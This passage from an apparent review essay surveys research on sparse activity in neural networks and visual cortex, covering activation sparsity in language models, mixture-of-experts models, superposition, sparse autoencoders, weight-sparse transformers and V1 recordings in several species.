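Most current language models use smooth, gated activation functions such as SwiGLU, which rarely output exactly zero, so counting zeros doesn't measure their sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues instead ask how many activations a trained model can do without. Their "top-p" rule keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, stopping once they make up at least a fraction p of the total. For example, suppose five activations have absolute values of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 10. With p = 0.8, the rule keeps the 5 and the 3 and sets the other three to zero, giving a sparsity of 60%.

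They then lower p until performance suffers. The "critical sparsity" is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy, here averaged over nine tasks, including reading comprehension and general knowledge. The table gives their results for the hidden units of Google's Gemma 3 models and the number of units per layer that remain nonzero.

| Model | Hidden units per layer | Critical sparsity | Units left |
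|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6,912 | 50% | about 3,400 |
| 4 billion | 10,240 | 59% | about 4,200 |
| 12 billion | 15,360 | 69% | about 4,700 |
| 27 billion | 21,504 | 74% | about 5,600 |

As in T5, larger models use a smaller share of their units but a greater number of them. Further training also matters, since the 27-billion-parameter model tolerated 84% zeros after its developers trained it to follow instructions. The trend with size was less regular in other model families. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tolerated 71% zeros, but the 7-billion-parameter model tolerated only 61%. Critical sparsity also varied widely between tasks, so a threshold that is safe for one use may be harmful for another.

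These percentages aren't comparable with the 2.7% in T5-Base. Skipping exact zeros never changes the output, whereas the top-p rule removes small contributions that do affect it. Critical sparsity therefore measures how much activity can be removed from a trained model before performance drops noticeably, not whether sparsity helped the model learn.

Activation sparsity has produced only modest speedups so far, about 1.3 to 1.5 times according to Szatkowski and colleagues. One difficulty is that identifying the small hidden activations takes more than two-thirds of the block's computation, so a faster method has to predict which ones will be small.

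### What the theorems guarantee

Two groups have proved that sparse activity can make learning easier in a mathematical sense. *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2023) derives a generalisation bound, a guaranteed upper limit on a network's error on new data. Bounds for deep networks often exceed 100% error, which makes them useless.

Their argument begins with a single input. Some rectifier units receive a drive so far below zero that small changes to the network's weights cannot switch them on. While those units stay off, the output depends only on the smaller network formed by the rest, and it is less sensitive to changes in the weights. The proof then uses PAC-Bayes theory, which gives better guarantees to networks that tolerate random changes to their weights and whose weights lie close to those of a reference network. With high probability,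 the error on new data is at most the sum of three terms:

- the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin;
- the share of training examples for which too few units are safely off, multiplied by twice the number of hidden layers;
- a term that grows with the distance from the reference network and shrinks as the number of examples increases.

Relying on more silent units lowers the margin needed in the bound's first term but increases the number of examples penalized in the second. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and it requires a reference network chosen without using the examples in the bound.

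Muthukumar and Sulam calculated the bound for networks trained on MNIST digits. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the bound fell below 100% when the reference network had been trained on a separate 5% of the data, but stayed close to 100% when the reference network's weights were all zero. Wider networks used a smaller share of their weights for each input, which probably kept the bound from rising much with width.

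A tighter bound does not show that sparsity causes generalisation. Suppose two networks both misclassify 2% of new images, but the upper bound on error is 60% for one and 90% for the other. The first bound is tighter because the proof can use that network's silent units, but this does not show that those units made the network more accurate. Good training might also produce both low error and stable silent units, without either causing the other.

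In *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations*, Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied how many examples a learner needs for functions that a rectifier network with n inputs and one hidden layer of s units can compute with at most k units active for any input. For an error of ε, a number of examples proportional to ksn/ε² is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without the limit on active units, the learner needs a number at least proportional to s²/ε². The sparse bound is therefore better only if s is much larger than kn.

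The blocks in T5-Base are nowhere near meeting that condition. With n = 768, s = 3,072 and k = 83, ksn is about 196 million, while s² is about 9 million. Awasthi and colleagues suspect that the factor n comes from their method of proof and isn't really needed. If they are right, the relevant figure would be ks, or about 255,000, which is 37 times smaller than s². (These figures ignore constants, and the 83 active units in T5-Base are an average, not a maximum.)

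Their other main result concerns computing time and assumes on-off inputs with every combination equally likely. Dense networks can compute parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on. Parity is very hard to learn from examples because changing any single input reverses the answer. Functions computed by sparsely active networks are less sensitive to such changes. If at most k units are active for any combination of inputs, and n is large compared with k², changing one randomly chosen input seldom changes which units are active. A polynomial of limited degree can therefore approximate the function, and ordinary regression can find that polynomial.

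This guarantee is far from practical. The method is regression on products of inputs, not the gradient training that real networks use, and the required degree of those products can grow with the eighth power of k. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about the inputs. With other input distributions, even a network with a single active unit can compute a parity, which a large family of algorithms needs an exponential number of queries to learn.

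In both results, sparsity helps by ruling out some functions that a dense network could compute, which is useful if the function to be learned isn't one of them. It doesn't follow that an ordinary network would learn an ordinary task less well if more of its units were active.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses sparsity on a larger scale. It replaces each feed-forward block with several blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers representing the token. It keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1. The layer then uses these weights to sum the chosen experts' outputs. As with k-winners-take-all, a few experts that score highly early in training could end up being chosen for every token, so training usually includes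 a penalty for uneven use.

The sparsity of a mixture-of-experts model is the share of experts it skips for each token, or 1 − k/E if it uses k of its E experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, a sparsity of about 94%. About 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time. Activity within each expert can also be sparse. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the units inside experts tolerated the removal of small activations at least as well as units in ordinary models did.

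The clearest benefit of sparse activity is that it saves computation. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token needs only about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters, but it can use all 30 billion to store what it has learned. If it outperforms an ordinary model that uses the same computation, the extra parameters can explain the difference, so the result isn't evidence that using few parameters at a time improves learning. To test that, researchers have to keep the total number of parameters fixed and vary how many are active.

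Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained enough models to make both kinds of comparison. The models came in three widths, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active for each token. Each was trained on 125 billion tokens of text. The tests included two that the researchers class as memorisation (TriviaQA, which contains factual questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage) and two sets of school mathematics problems (GSM8K and GSM-Plus).

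Adding experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed makes a model both larger and sparser. This steadily improved text prediction and scores on the memorisation tests. Scores on the mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, even though text prediction was still improving. With little computation per token, sparser models did better on all four tests. With more, they still did better on memorisation, but denser models did better on mathematics. Models trained mainly on Python code showed the same reversal on two programming tests.

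When total size was held constant, models with more active experts consistently did better on the reasoning tests, so greater sparsity hurt reasoning. But activating more experts also means more computation per token, and Nakamura and colleagues think reasoning depends on that computation. They found that the number of active experts had almost no effect if the number of active parameters stayed the same.

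Their second explanation is that each expert gets too little training data. If the router sends each token to two experts and spreads tokens evenly, each expert in a layer of eight is trained on a quarter of the tokens, or about 31 billion, while each expert in a layer of 256 is trained on less than 1%, or about 1 billion. Lin and colleagues had made the same argument about silent rectifiers. Reasoning scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all parameters, which for this amount of text means a model with roughly 6 billion parameters. Memorisation kept improving beyond that size, presumably because more parameters can store more facts. Theories of the cerebellum, discussed later, offer another account of why the best coding level depends on the task.

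Generating 128 answers to each problem and taking the most frequent did not remove the decline in mathematics, and neither did further training with rewards on mathematics problems. Both are common ways to improve a finished model, and both raised scores overall, but the largest, sparsest models still fell behind. However, changing the learning rate or the starting weights produced similar gaps between text prediction and reasoning, so sparsity is not the only possible cause.

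Earlier work summarised by Nakamura and colleagues is partly consistent with this. Jelassi and colleagues (2025) found that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. Abnar and colleagues (2025) worked out the best sparsity for a given computing budget, and Kimi K2's developers (2025) reported that greater sparsity improves text prediction. The mathematics results suggest that a level of sparsity chosen for text prediction alone can be too high for reasoning. But those results come from models trained on a single amount of text, and Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more text the best models would be sparser, possibly even for reasoning.

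## Whether sparsity separates mixed-up features

Glorot and colleagues hoped that sparse hidden layers would also be disentangled, with different units representing different properties of the input. Low activity does not guarantee this, because a unit can be inactive for most photographs and still respond to two unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

### Why data alone are not enough

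Suppose that pictures of a ball vary in two independent properties, size u and brightness v, each measured from its average, and that both follow the same bell curve. Then s = (u + v)/√2 and d = (u − v)/√2 are also independent and follow that bell curve. A network with one unit for s and one for d can describe every picture as accurately as a network with units for u and v, but both of its units mix size with brightness. There is no way to tell from the pictures alone that u and v are the right pair.

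*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent, continuous factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on all the old ones. A method that uses only the data can't tell these sets apart, so it needs a further assumption about the data or the network. Independent component analysis, for example, can recover the factors if the inputs are weighted sums of them and the factors don't follow bell curves.

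Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. Each method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (ten in this study) and reconstructs the image from them. A penalty during training is meant to keep the numbers independent. Across more than 12,000 trained models, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels for the true factors.

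### When low activity gives one factor per unit

Low activity is one candidate for the missing assumption. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that it does separate factors under these conditions:

- the factors are independent, with a mean of zero, the same variance and the same range, from −a to a;
- each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a baseline;
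- activity is never negative;
- the total variance of the activities is fixed, so the network can't save energy by falling silent.

If activities must be non-negative and energy is the average sum of their squares, energy is lowest only when no unit responds to more than one factor, because a unit that mixes factors needs a higher baseline. For example, if two factors, e₁ and e₂, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, a unit that follows e₁ alone needs a baseline of 1 to stay non-negative. A unit that follows (e₁ + e₂)/√2 can fall to −1.41, so it needs a baseline of 1.41, which uses more energy.

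A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct them through a linear readout. It requires the mixing to preserve angles and relative lengths, and the readout weights to have a fixed total size. The published version left out the condition that activities are weighted sums of the factors. In a later correction, Whittington and colleagues showed that the theorem fails without it. Their counterexample uses four rectifier units, which encode the positive and negative parts of (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and of (e₁ − e₂)/√2. All four units mix the factors, but together they use half the energy of the best weighted-sum code with the same total readout weight.

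The table shows both kinds of code for the two factors above. The two-unit codes have smaller readout weights, so the fair comparison is between each mixed code and the separate code above it.

| Code for two factors | Average sum of squares | Average sum of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Two units with baselines, one factor each | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Two units with baselines, mixed | 4.67 | 2.83 |
| Four rectifier units, one factor each | 0.67 | 1.00 |
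| Four rectifier units, mixed | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Mixing features takes a lot of extra energy when units have baselines, but none when they are pairs of rectifiers. With pairs, an L1 penalty on activity would slightly favour mixing. The paired arrangement is also sparser, since one unit of each pair is always silent.

In the simulations, too, networks trained on six independent factors separated them only when activity was non-negative and the training penalised both activity and weights. Sparsity penalties on activity or weights did not separate the factors. Whittington and colleagues conclude that rectifiers help here because their outputs are never negative, not because they produce zeros.

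For categories, where exactly one is present at a time, a sparsity penalty did produce units that each represented one category. This is because a penalty on activity favours separate units when properties seldom occur together. In the four-rectifier example, if e₁ has a value of 1 and e₂ is absent, the separate code has a total activity of 1, while the mixed code has 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41.

### More features than units

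That argument assumes there are enough units for every property. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens when there aren't. They call the properties that a network might represent "features", and they use "superposition" for the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions (one dimension per unit). Their simplest network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

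h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. To recover a feature, the network measures how far h points in that direction, adds an adjustable constant from b, and sets negative results to zero. In the training data, each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on more important features count more.

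When a network has two hidden dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how often the features occur. If all five are always present, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. If each is present 20% of the time, it stores four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

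Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with a value of 1 adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour. It adds cos 144° = −0.81 to each of the other two. If every direction has length 1, a constant of −0.31 is just enough to remove the false signals:

| Features present | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only, before the constant and rectifier | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
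| 1 only, final output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, before the constant and rectifier | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3, final output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 occurs alone, the network recovers it, though at a reduced value. When features 1 and 3 occur together, it recovers neither and outputs feature 2, which is absent. The pentagon is a good solution only if features rarely occur together. Two or more of the five features are present in 26% of inputs when each occurs 20% of the time, but in only 8% when each occurs 10% of the time.

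In the smallest case, two equally important features, each present with probability p, share one hidden dimension. The network can store one perfectly and always output the average for the other, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store the difference x₁ − x₂ and read the positive part as feature 1 and the negative part as feature 2. This fails only when both features are present, and its expected error is p²/3. Mixing the features therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 10%, the error is about nine times smaller.

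The hidden layer in these networks has no activation function, so there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with a single unit. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained versions with rectifiers in the hidden layer. The table shows the best solutions they found for ten features and five hidden units.

| How often each feature is present | Units with one feature | Mixed units | Features stored |
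|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the bottom row, each feature activates a different pair of units, and five units form exactly ten pairs.

"Sparse" can describe the data or the hidden layer, with opposite effects on mixing. When the data are sparse, meaning that each feature is rarely present, a network with too few units is more likely to mix features. Sparsity in the hidden layer can discourage mixing. When Elhage and colleagues added an L1 penalty on hidden activity, superposition disappeared, but the error rose because the network no longer stored the less important features. Most features of real data are probably rare, since few sentences mention any given person and few image patches contain a dog. Training on such data therefore encourages mixing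 even if most of the network's units are silent at any moment.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the degree of superposition in a toy model also depends on the strength of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights. Elhage and colleagues also point out that mixing features is useful because units are scarce. If silent units used no computation, a network could have a separate unit for every feature. Mixture-of-experts models skip the computation for some silent units, so they should have less superposition than ordinary models that use the same amount of computation.

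### Making units compete

Most attempts to obtain cleaner units have aimed more at making networks readable to people than at improving learning. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the activation function of transformers so that units in a layer suppress one another. The new function multiplies each input x by eˣ and divides by the sum of eˣ over the layer. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature therefore keeps its strength if it has its own unit but loses most of it if it is spread thinly over many.

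This change alone made the models perform like standard ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activity to a standard size, restored normal performance. Human judges looked at the passages that most strongly activated 60 units from each model, without knowing which model each unit came from. They counted a unit as interpretable if, within a minute or two, they found one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five units out of 60, which could easily be chance.

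The normalisation step complicates even the better results. It enlarges weak activity, so features spread over many units can survive in small activations that the judges never saw. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this and later became more pessimistic about their test, because a unit can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many when weakly active. The loss and recovery of performance may be the more useful finding because it suggests that real language models benefit from superposition, though Elhage and colleagues describe this evidence as circumstantial.

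### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders apply dictionary learning to the activity of one layer of a network, encoding it in a much wider layer that can have millions of units. They leave the original network unchanged. If the network stores rare features in superposition, a sparse autoencoder may recover them. But the sparse code is the researchers' description of the network's activity, and finding one doesn't show that the network itself uses a sparse code.

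One way to check the description is to train a simple classifier to detect some property from a model's internal activity, a method called probing. If a sparse autoencoder has isolated the right features, a classifier should learn more easily from them than from the original activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this in conditions where clean features ought to help most, such as with few training examples or many wrong labels. Sparse features did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

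This result counts against the idea that sparse features make learning easier in general. It is weaker evidence against using them to interpret networks, because a sparse autoencoder may find a property that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can find only the property its labels describe. Such discoveries may be unreliable, though. In the 2026 experiment with paraphrased text described earlier, rarely used features became less reliable as researchers allowed more units to be active.

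### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the connections sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also mildly limited activity, allowing one unit in four to be active.

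To measure how easy the models were to understand, they used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average activity while keeping the error below a set level. They then counted the connections among the remaining parts, which are called a circuit. At the same overall error in predicting code, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense ones.

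The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One unit detected quotation marks of either kind, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then used the first unit to find the opening mark and copied the second unit's value to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is better evidence of understanding a circuit than giving a unit a plausible label.

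In a model of fixed size, reducing the number of non-zero weights made circuits smaller and easier to read but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both. The sparse models still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some units still mixed concepts, especially in circuits for harder tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

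These findings seem to conflict with the simulations in which a sparsity penalty on weights did not separate factors. The difference may be due to the data, since the six factors in those simulations were present in every example, whereas a quotation mark or a nested list appears in only a small part of a program. The transformers also had a limit on activity, so sparse weights alone may not explain their readability.

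### Readable codes and learning

A code that is easier for people to read is not necessarily easier for a network to learn from. Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled codes help learning by training classifiers to recover the true factors from their models' representations. They divided accuracy after 100 labelled examples by accuracy after 10,000, so a higher ratio means the classifier needed less data to do well. Predicting the factors themselves should favour disentangled codes, but higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher ratios. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion. Few of the models were well disentangled, however, so a more disentangled code might still have helped.

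For some tasks, giving each feature its own unit is a disadvantage. In the XOR problem described earlier, a code with one unit for each of the two inputs is perfectly disentangled, but a linear readout can't solve the problem without at least one unit that mixes them. The same trade-off appears in prefrontal cortex, where many neurons respond to combinations of properties.

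## Tests of whether visual cortex works to make its activity sparser

A brain, like a rectifier network, can have sparse activity without being optimised for sparsity. V1 neurons are so selective that most of them will be quiet for most images whatever the cortex is optimising. Physiologists have therefore studied how sparseness changes with larger stimuli, with visual experience, and when the animal is awake rather than anaesthetised.

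### Larger natural scenes

Vinje and Gallant recorded 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys watched movies that simulated what they would see while looking around a photograph. The smallest movies covered only the recorded neuron's receptive field, and the largest were four times as wide.

| Width of movie, in receptive fields | Lifetime sparseness | Lifetime sparseness, averaged within fixations | Kurtosis of pooled responses |
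|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 10.2 |

The third column removes the effect of timing. Each simulated eye movement sets off a burst of spikes that quickly dies down, and this alone makes responses look sparse. Averaging over each fixation (the pause between eye movements) lowers the values, but the trend remains. The last column pools all neurons and movie frames as a stand-in for population sparseness. Different neurons' responses also became less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to a movie as a vector, so that two neurons that never fire to the same frames are 90° apart. The average angle between neurons rose from 51° to 67°.

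Competition between units would produce this, and the surround did suppress responses about 4.5 times as often as it enhanced them. But suppression can make responses sparser without any optimisation. For example, a neuron that fires 12, 6, 4 and 2 spikes to four frames has a lifetime sparseness of 0.37. If the surround halves every response, the value stays the same. If it subtracts four spikes from each, leaving 8, 2, 0 and 0, the value rises to 0.84. Any inhibition that acts like a higher threshold will have this effect.

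One of Vinje and Gallant's control experiments also fits this simpler account. In 22 neurons, rapidly changing gratings produced about the same sparseness as natural movies, whereas a code adapted to natural scenes might produce different sparseness for the two.

### Two predictions, tested in ferrets and rats

Berkes and colleagues argued that high sparseness means little without a comparison, since nobody knows how sparse V1 activity would be if V1 were not optimising for sparseness. They used a sparse coding model with 48 units to derive two predictions about how sparseness should change.

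The first prediction was that sparseness should increase with visual experience. As the model learned from natural images, its Treves-Rolls population and lifetime sparseness rose steadily, as did its "activity sparseness", the share of units with activity below a threshold.

The second was that sparseness should be greatest when the animal is awake, because sparse coding depends on competition between units. In the earlier two-unit example, unit 2 silenced unit 1. If the inhibition between them is half as strong, both stay active, at about 1.25 and 1.00, and together they overshoot the input. Weakening the inhibitory connections in the full model lowered all three measures of sparseness. Berkes and colleagues expected anaesthesia to lower them in a real cortex too.

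To test the first prediction, Berkes and colleagues used 16 electrodes to record activity in V1 while awake ferrets watched the trailer for *The Matrix*. The 15 ferrets ranged in age from about 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days. All three measures of sparseness fell with age. The Spearman correlation, which is −1 if a quantity is always lower in the older of two animals, was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness. If there were no real trend, a correlation this strong would arise less than 1% of the time for each measure. Activity on different electrodes also became more interdependent with age (a correlation of 0.73), which they thought was the reason for the drop in population sparseness.

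To test the second prediction, Berkes and colleagues recorded 39 units in three adult rats, awake and at four depths of isoflurane anaesthesia, as the rats watched a film of a walk through a forest. All three measures of sparseness rose with deeper anaesthesia. Both results were the opposite of what the model predicted, and they concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness. They suggested that the sparse activity found in earlier studies was a side effect of selectivity, or was exaggerated by anaesthesia.

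### What the electrodes recorded

Most of these recordings were multi-unit, meaning that each electrode picked up spikes from several neurons and the analysis treated them as one neuron. This makes activity look denser than it is. Berkes and colleagues replied that their conclusions rest on comparisons between conditions, so underestimating sparseness in every condition doesn't matter.

That reply holds only if the underestimate is the same at every age. If each neuron is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, an electrode registers activity 27% of the time when it picks up three neurons and 41% of the time when it picks up five. Berkes and colleagues set the voltage threshold for each ferret electrode by hand, and the tissue around the electrodes was still maturing in the younger animals. There is no sign that electrodes picked up more neurons in older ferrets, but the published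 data can't rule it out.

Multi-unit recordings can also mix cells that behave differently. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, a 2013 study of cats, notes that large natural scenes may make activity sparser only in excitatory neurons, since another group had found that activity became less sparse in inhibitory ones.

Changes in overall firing rate can also affect measured sparseness. The Treves-Rolls measure doesn't change if every rate doubles, but it does if the spikes are counted in very short windows, such as the 10-millisecond windows used in the ferret analysis. Suppose each of 16 electrodes independently has a 10% chance of registering one spike in a window. If we exclude empty windows, as Berkes and colleagues did, population sparseness averages 0.94. If the chance is 20%, it averages 0.85, although no electrode has become less selective.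 A general increase in firing as ferrets mature could therefore lower the measured values, and a general decrease under anaesthesia could raise them. Berkes and colleagues did see firing rates fall in the rats.

This means the results may reflect how excitable the cortex is rather than how it represents images. The original predictions still fail, because a cortex that was minimising its activity should not become more active with experience.

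### What anaesthesia disrupts

The rat experiment also depends on how isoflurane affects the cortex. Berkes and colleagues cite evidence that low doses leave visual input to the cortex mostly intact while disrupting feedback and the connections within the cortex. To check that input still arrived, they showed the rats a screen flashing 3.75 times a second. Anaesthesia reduced both the response and the background activity, so the signal-to-noise ratio did not change significantly. This shows that V1 still received information about overall brightness, but not that it received the same fine detail.

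A larger difficulty is that the model experiment weakened inhibition between units, while anaesthetics can strengthen inhibition. Hentschke, Schwarz and Antkowiak (2005), whom Berkes and colleagues cite, reported that volatile anaesthetics strongly reduce firing in the cortex and increase inhibition through GABA-A receptors. More inhibition should make activity sparser. Sparse coding could therefore predict either more or less sparse activity under anaesthesia, depending on which effect is stronger, so the anaesthesia result is weaker evidence against sparse coding than the ferret result.

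### Models that become less sparse as they learn

Zylberberg and DeWeese accepted the ferret data but disputed the first prediction. In their spiking network, a homeostatic rule adjusts each neuron's threshold until the neuron reaches a target average firing rate. When they started the network with high thresholds and strong inhibition, its activity was sparser than the target allowed, and all three measures fell as it learned. All three rose when the network started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. The two versions ended up with very similar sparseness, and their receptive fields matched those of macaques equally well. Summing the activity of random groups of eight neurons, to imitate multi-unit recording, made the changes larger but did not reverse them.

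Zylberberg and DeWeese got the same result with Olshausen and Field's original program by changing only the starting patterns. If the patterns start out faint, a unit needs a large activation to represent anything. The penalty on activity then shuts off all but the most useful units, so the code begins very sparse and becomes denser as the patterns grow stronger. If the patterns start out too strong, the code begins dense and becomes sparser. The model used by Berkes and colleagues could not show this because it kept every pattern at a fixed strength.

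Sparse coding is therefore compatible with the ferret results. Its objective also includes accuracy, so a young cortex that represents images badly could improve by becoming more active, as long as the gain in accuracy outweighed the added activity. A full test would have to measure both accuracy and activity, and the ferret study measured only activity.

If, as this defence holds, sparse coding allows sparseness to rise or fall during development, then neither trend is evidence for or against the theory, and a rise in the ferrets would not have supported it. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that such trends are "not very informative" about what the cortex is optimising. Their version of the theory also makes the weaker claim that the network maintains a level of sparseness rather than maximising it. The researcher chooses the target firing rate, and the network moves toward it from above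 or below.

The homeostatic account becomes somewhat testable again if the starting point can be measured. *Synaptic and intrinsic mechanisms underlying development of cortical direction selectivity* reports that V1 neurons in visually experienced ferrets had lower spike thresholds and fired more than those in inexperienced ferrets. Thresholds also fell in the model when it became less sparse. In mice, however, *Postnatal development of electrophysiological and morphological properties* found that thresholds rose and neurons became less excitable after eye opening. The homeostatic account therefore suggests that activity in mice should become sparser with age. Even if it does, this would support the homeostatic account more than sparse coding, because a neuron might regulate its firing rate for many reasons other than making activity sparse.

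The reply also accounts for only part of the evidence. Zylberberg and DeWeese concede that the growing dependence between neurons is hard to reconcile with models like theirs, which reduce correlations, and that the differences between awake and anaesthetised animals may also be a problem. But Hunt and colleagues showed that sparse coding predicts how receptive fields change in animals reared with abnormal visual input. The theory has predicted the shapes of receptive fields better than levels of activity.

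### Natural and scrambled movies

Another way to test for adaptation to natural scenes is to compare responses to natural movies and scrambled versions of them. In *Population code in mouse V1 facilitates read-out of natural scenes* (2014), Froudarakis, Berens and colleagues filmed movies with a camera on a mouse's head. They scrambled the movies to remove edges and objects while preserving average brightness, contrast and correlations between pairs of pixels. They recorded up to about 500 neurons at a time as mice watched both versions, using a microscope that detects the calcium signals accompanying spikes.

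In anaesthetised mice, population sparseness was 0.26 for natural movies and 0.21 for scrambled ones, and it was higher for natural movies at 293 of 315 recording sites. Lifetime sparseness was 0.35 for natural movies and 0.28 for scrambled ones. Average firing was almost identical for the two, so overall activity can't explain these differences. The results differ from Vinje and Gallant's with gratings, perhaps because scrambling leaves the movies' simpler statistics unchanged, which makes the comparison closer.

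Natural scenes were also easier to tell apart than scrambled ones. A linear classifier deciding which of two half-second scenes a mouse was watching extracted 0.25 bits of information for natural movies and 0.19 for scrambled ones, where 1 bit is perfect performance. If errors are equally likely in both directions, these values correspond to about 79% and 75% correct. Across recording sites, the difference in population sparseness best predicted this improvement.

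The reason may be geometric. If each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate of a point, population sparseness depends on the angle between the line from the origin to that point and the diagonal, where all neurons fire equally. The two average values correspond to angles of about 31° and 27°. Responses further from the diagonal have more room to spread apart, and Froudarakis and colleagues found that responses to natural scenes did spread apart more.

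However, the experiment changed the movies, not the coding level. Responses to natural movies were also more consistent across showings, which helps a classifier. Sparser responses are not always easier to read out. In a simple model in which each neuron filters the image and sets negative values to zero, responses to natural images were sparser but harder to tell apart, because average activity dropped. The model matched the data only when its responses adapted to the type of image or when each neuron's response was divided by its neighbours' activity. Froudarakis and colleagues say their data do not provide evidence for sparse coding as such, partly because the neurons' responses were fairly strongly correlated.

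### Active and passive viewing

In the same study, natural movies had much the same effects in awake mice that were running or moving their whiskers as in anaesthetised mice. When the awake mice sat still, however, natural movies evoked less activity than scrambled ones and were harder to tell apart. The result of comparing awake and anaesthetised animals may therefore depend on what the awake animals are doing, and Berkes and colleagues did not distinguish between these behavioural states in their restrained rats.

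Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, compared passive and active viewing in awake macaques. In the passive condition, a picture appeared while the monkey held its gaze still. In the active condition, the monkey looked around the picture, and each new fixation counted as a stimulus. Of 217 neurons, 116 responded to the picture's appearance and 187 responded to fixations. Lifetime sparseness was also higher during active viewing, though the difference was significant only in the upper layers of V1. The difference remained when the researchers compared image patches of similar contrast.

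More neurons can respond even as sparseness rises, because a neuron can respond reliably to a few stimuli and not to the rest. The study did not measure population sparseness, so it doesn't show whether fewer neurons were active at any one moment. The monkeys also made about 14 to 18 fixations per picture, and the extra data may have made weak responses easier to detect.

Ito and colleagues attribute the extra sparseness to prediction. A monkey that chooses where to look next can anticipate what it will see, and feedback from higher areas might suppress responses to whatever it expects. Berkes and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that feedback and connections within V1 make activity in awake animals denser and more interdependent as the cortex resolves ambiguities. Neither experiment manipulated feedback, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

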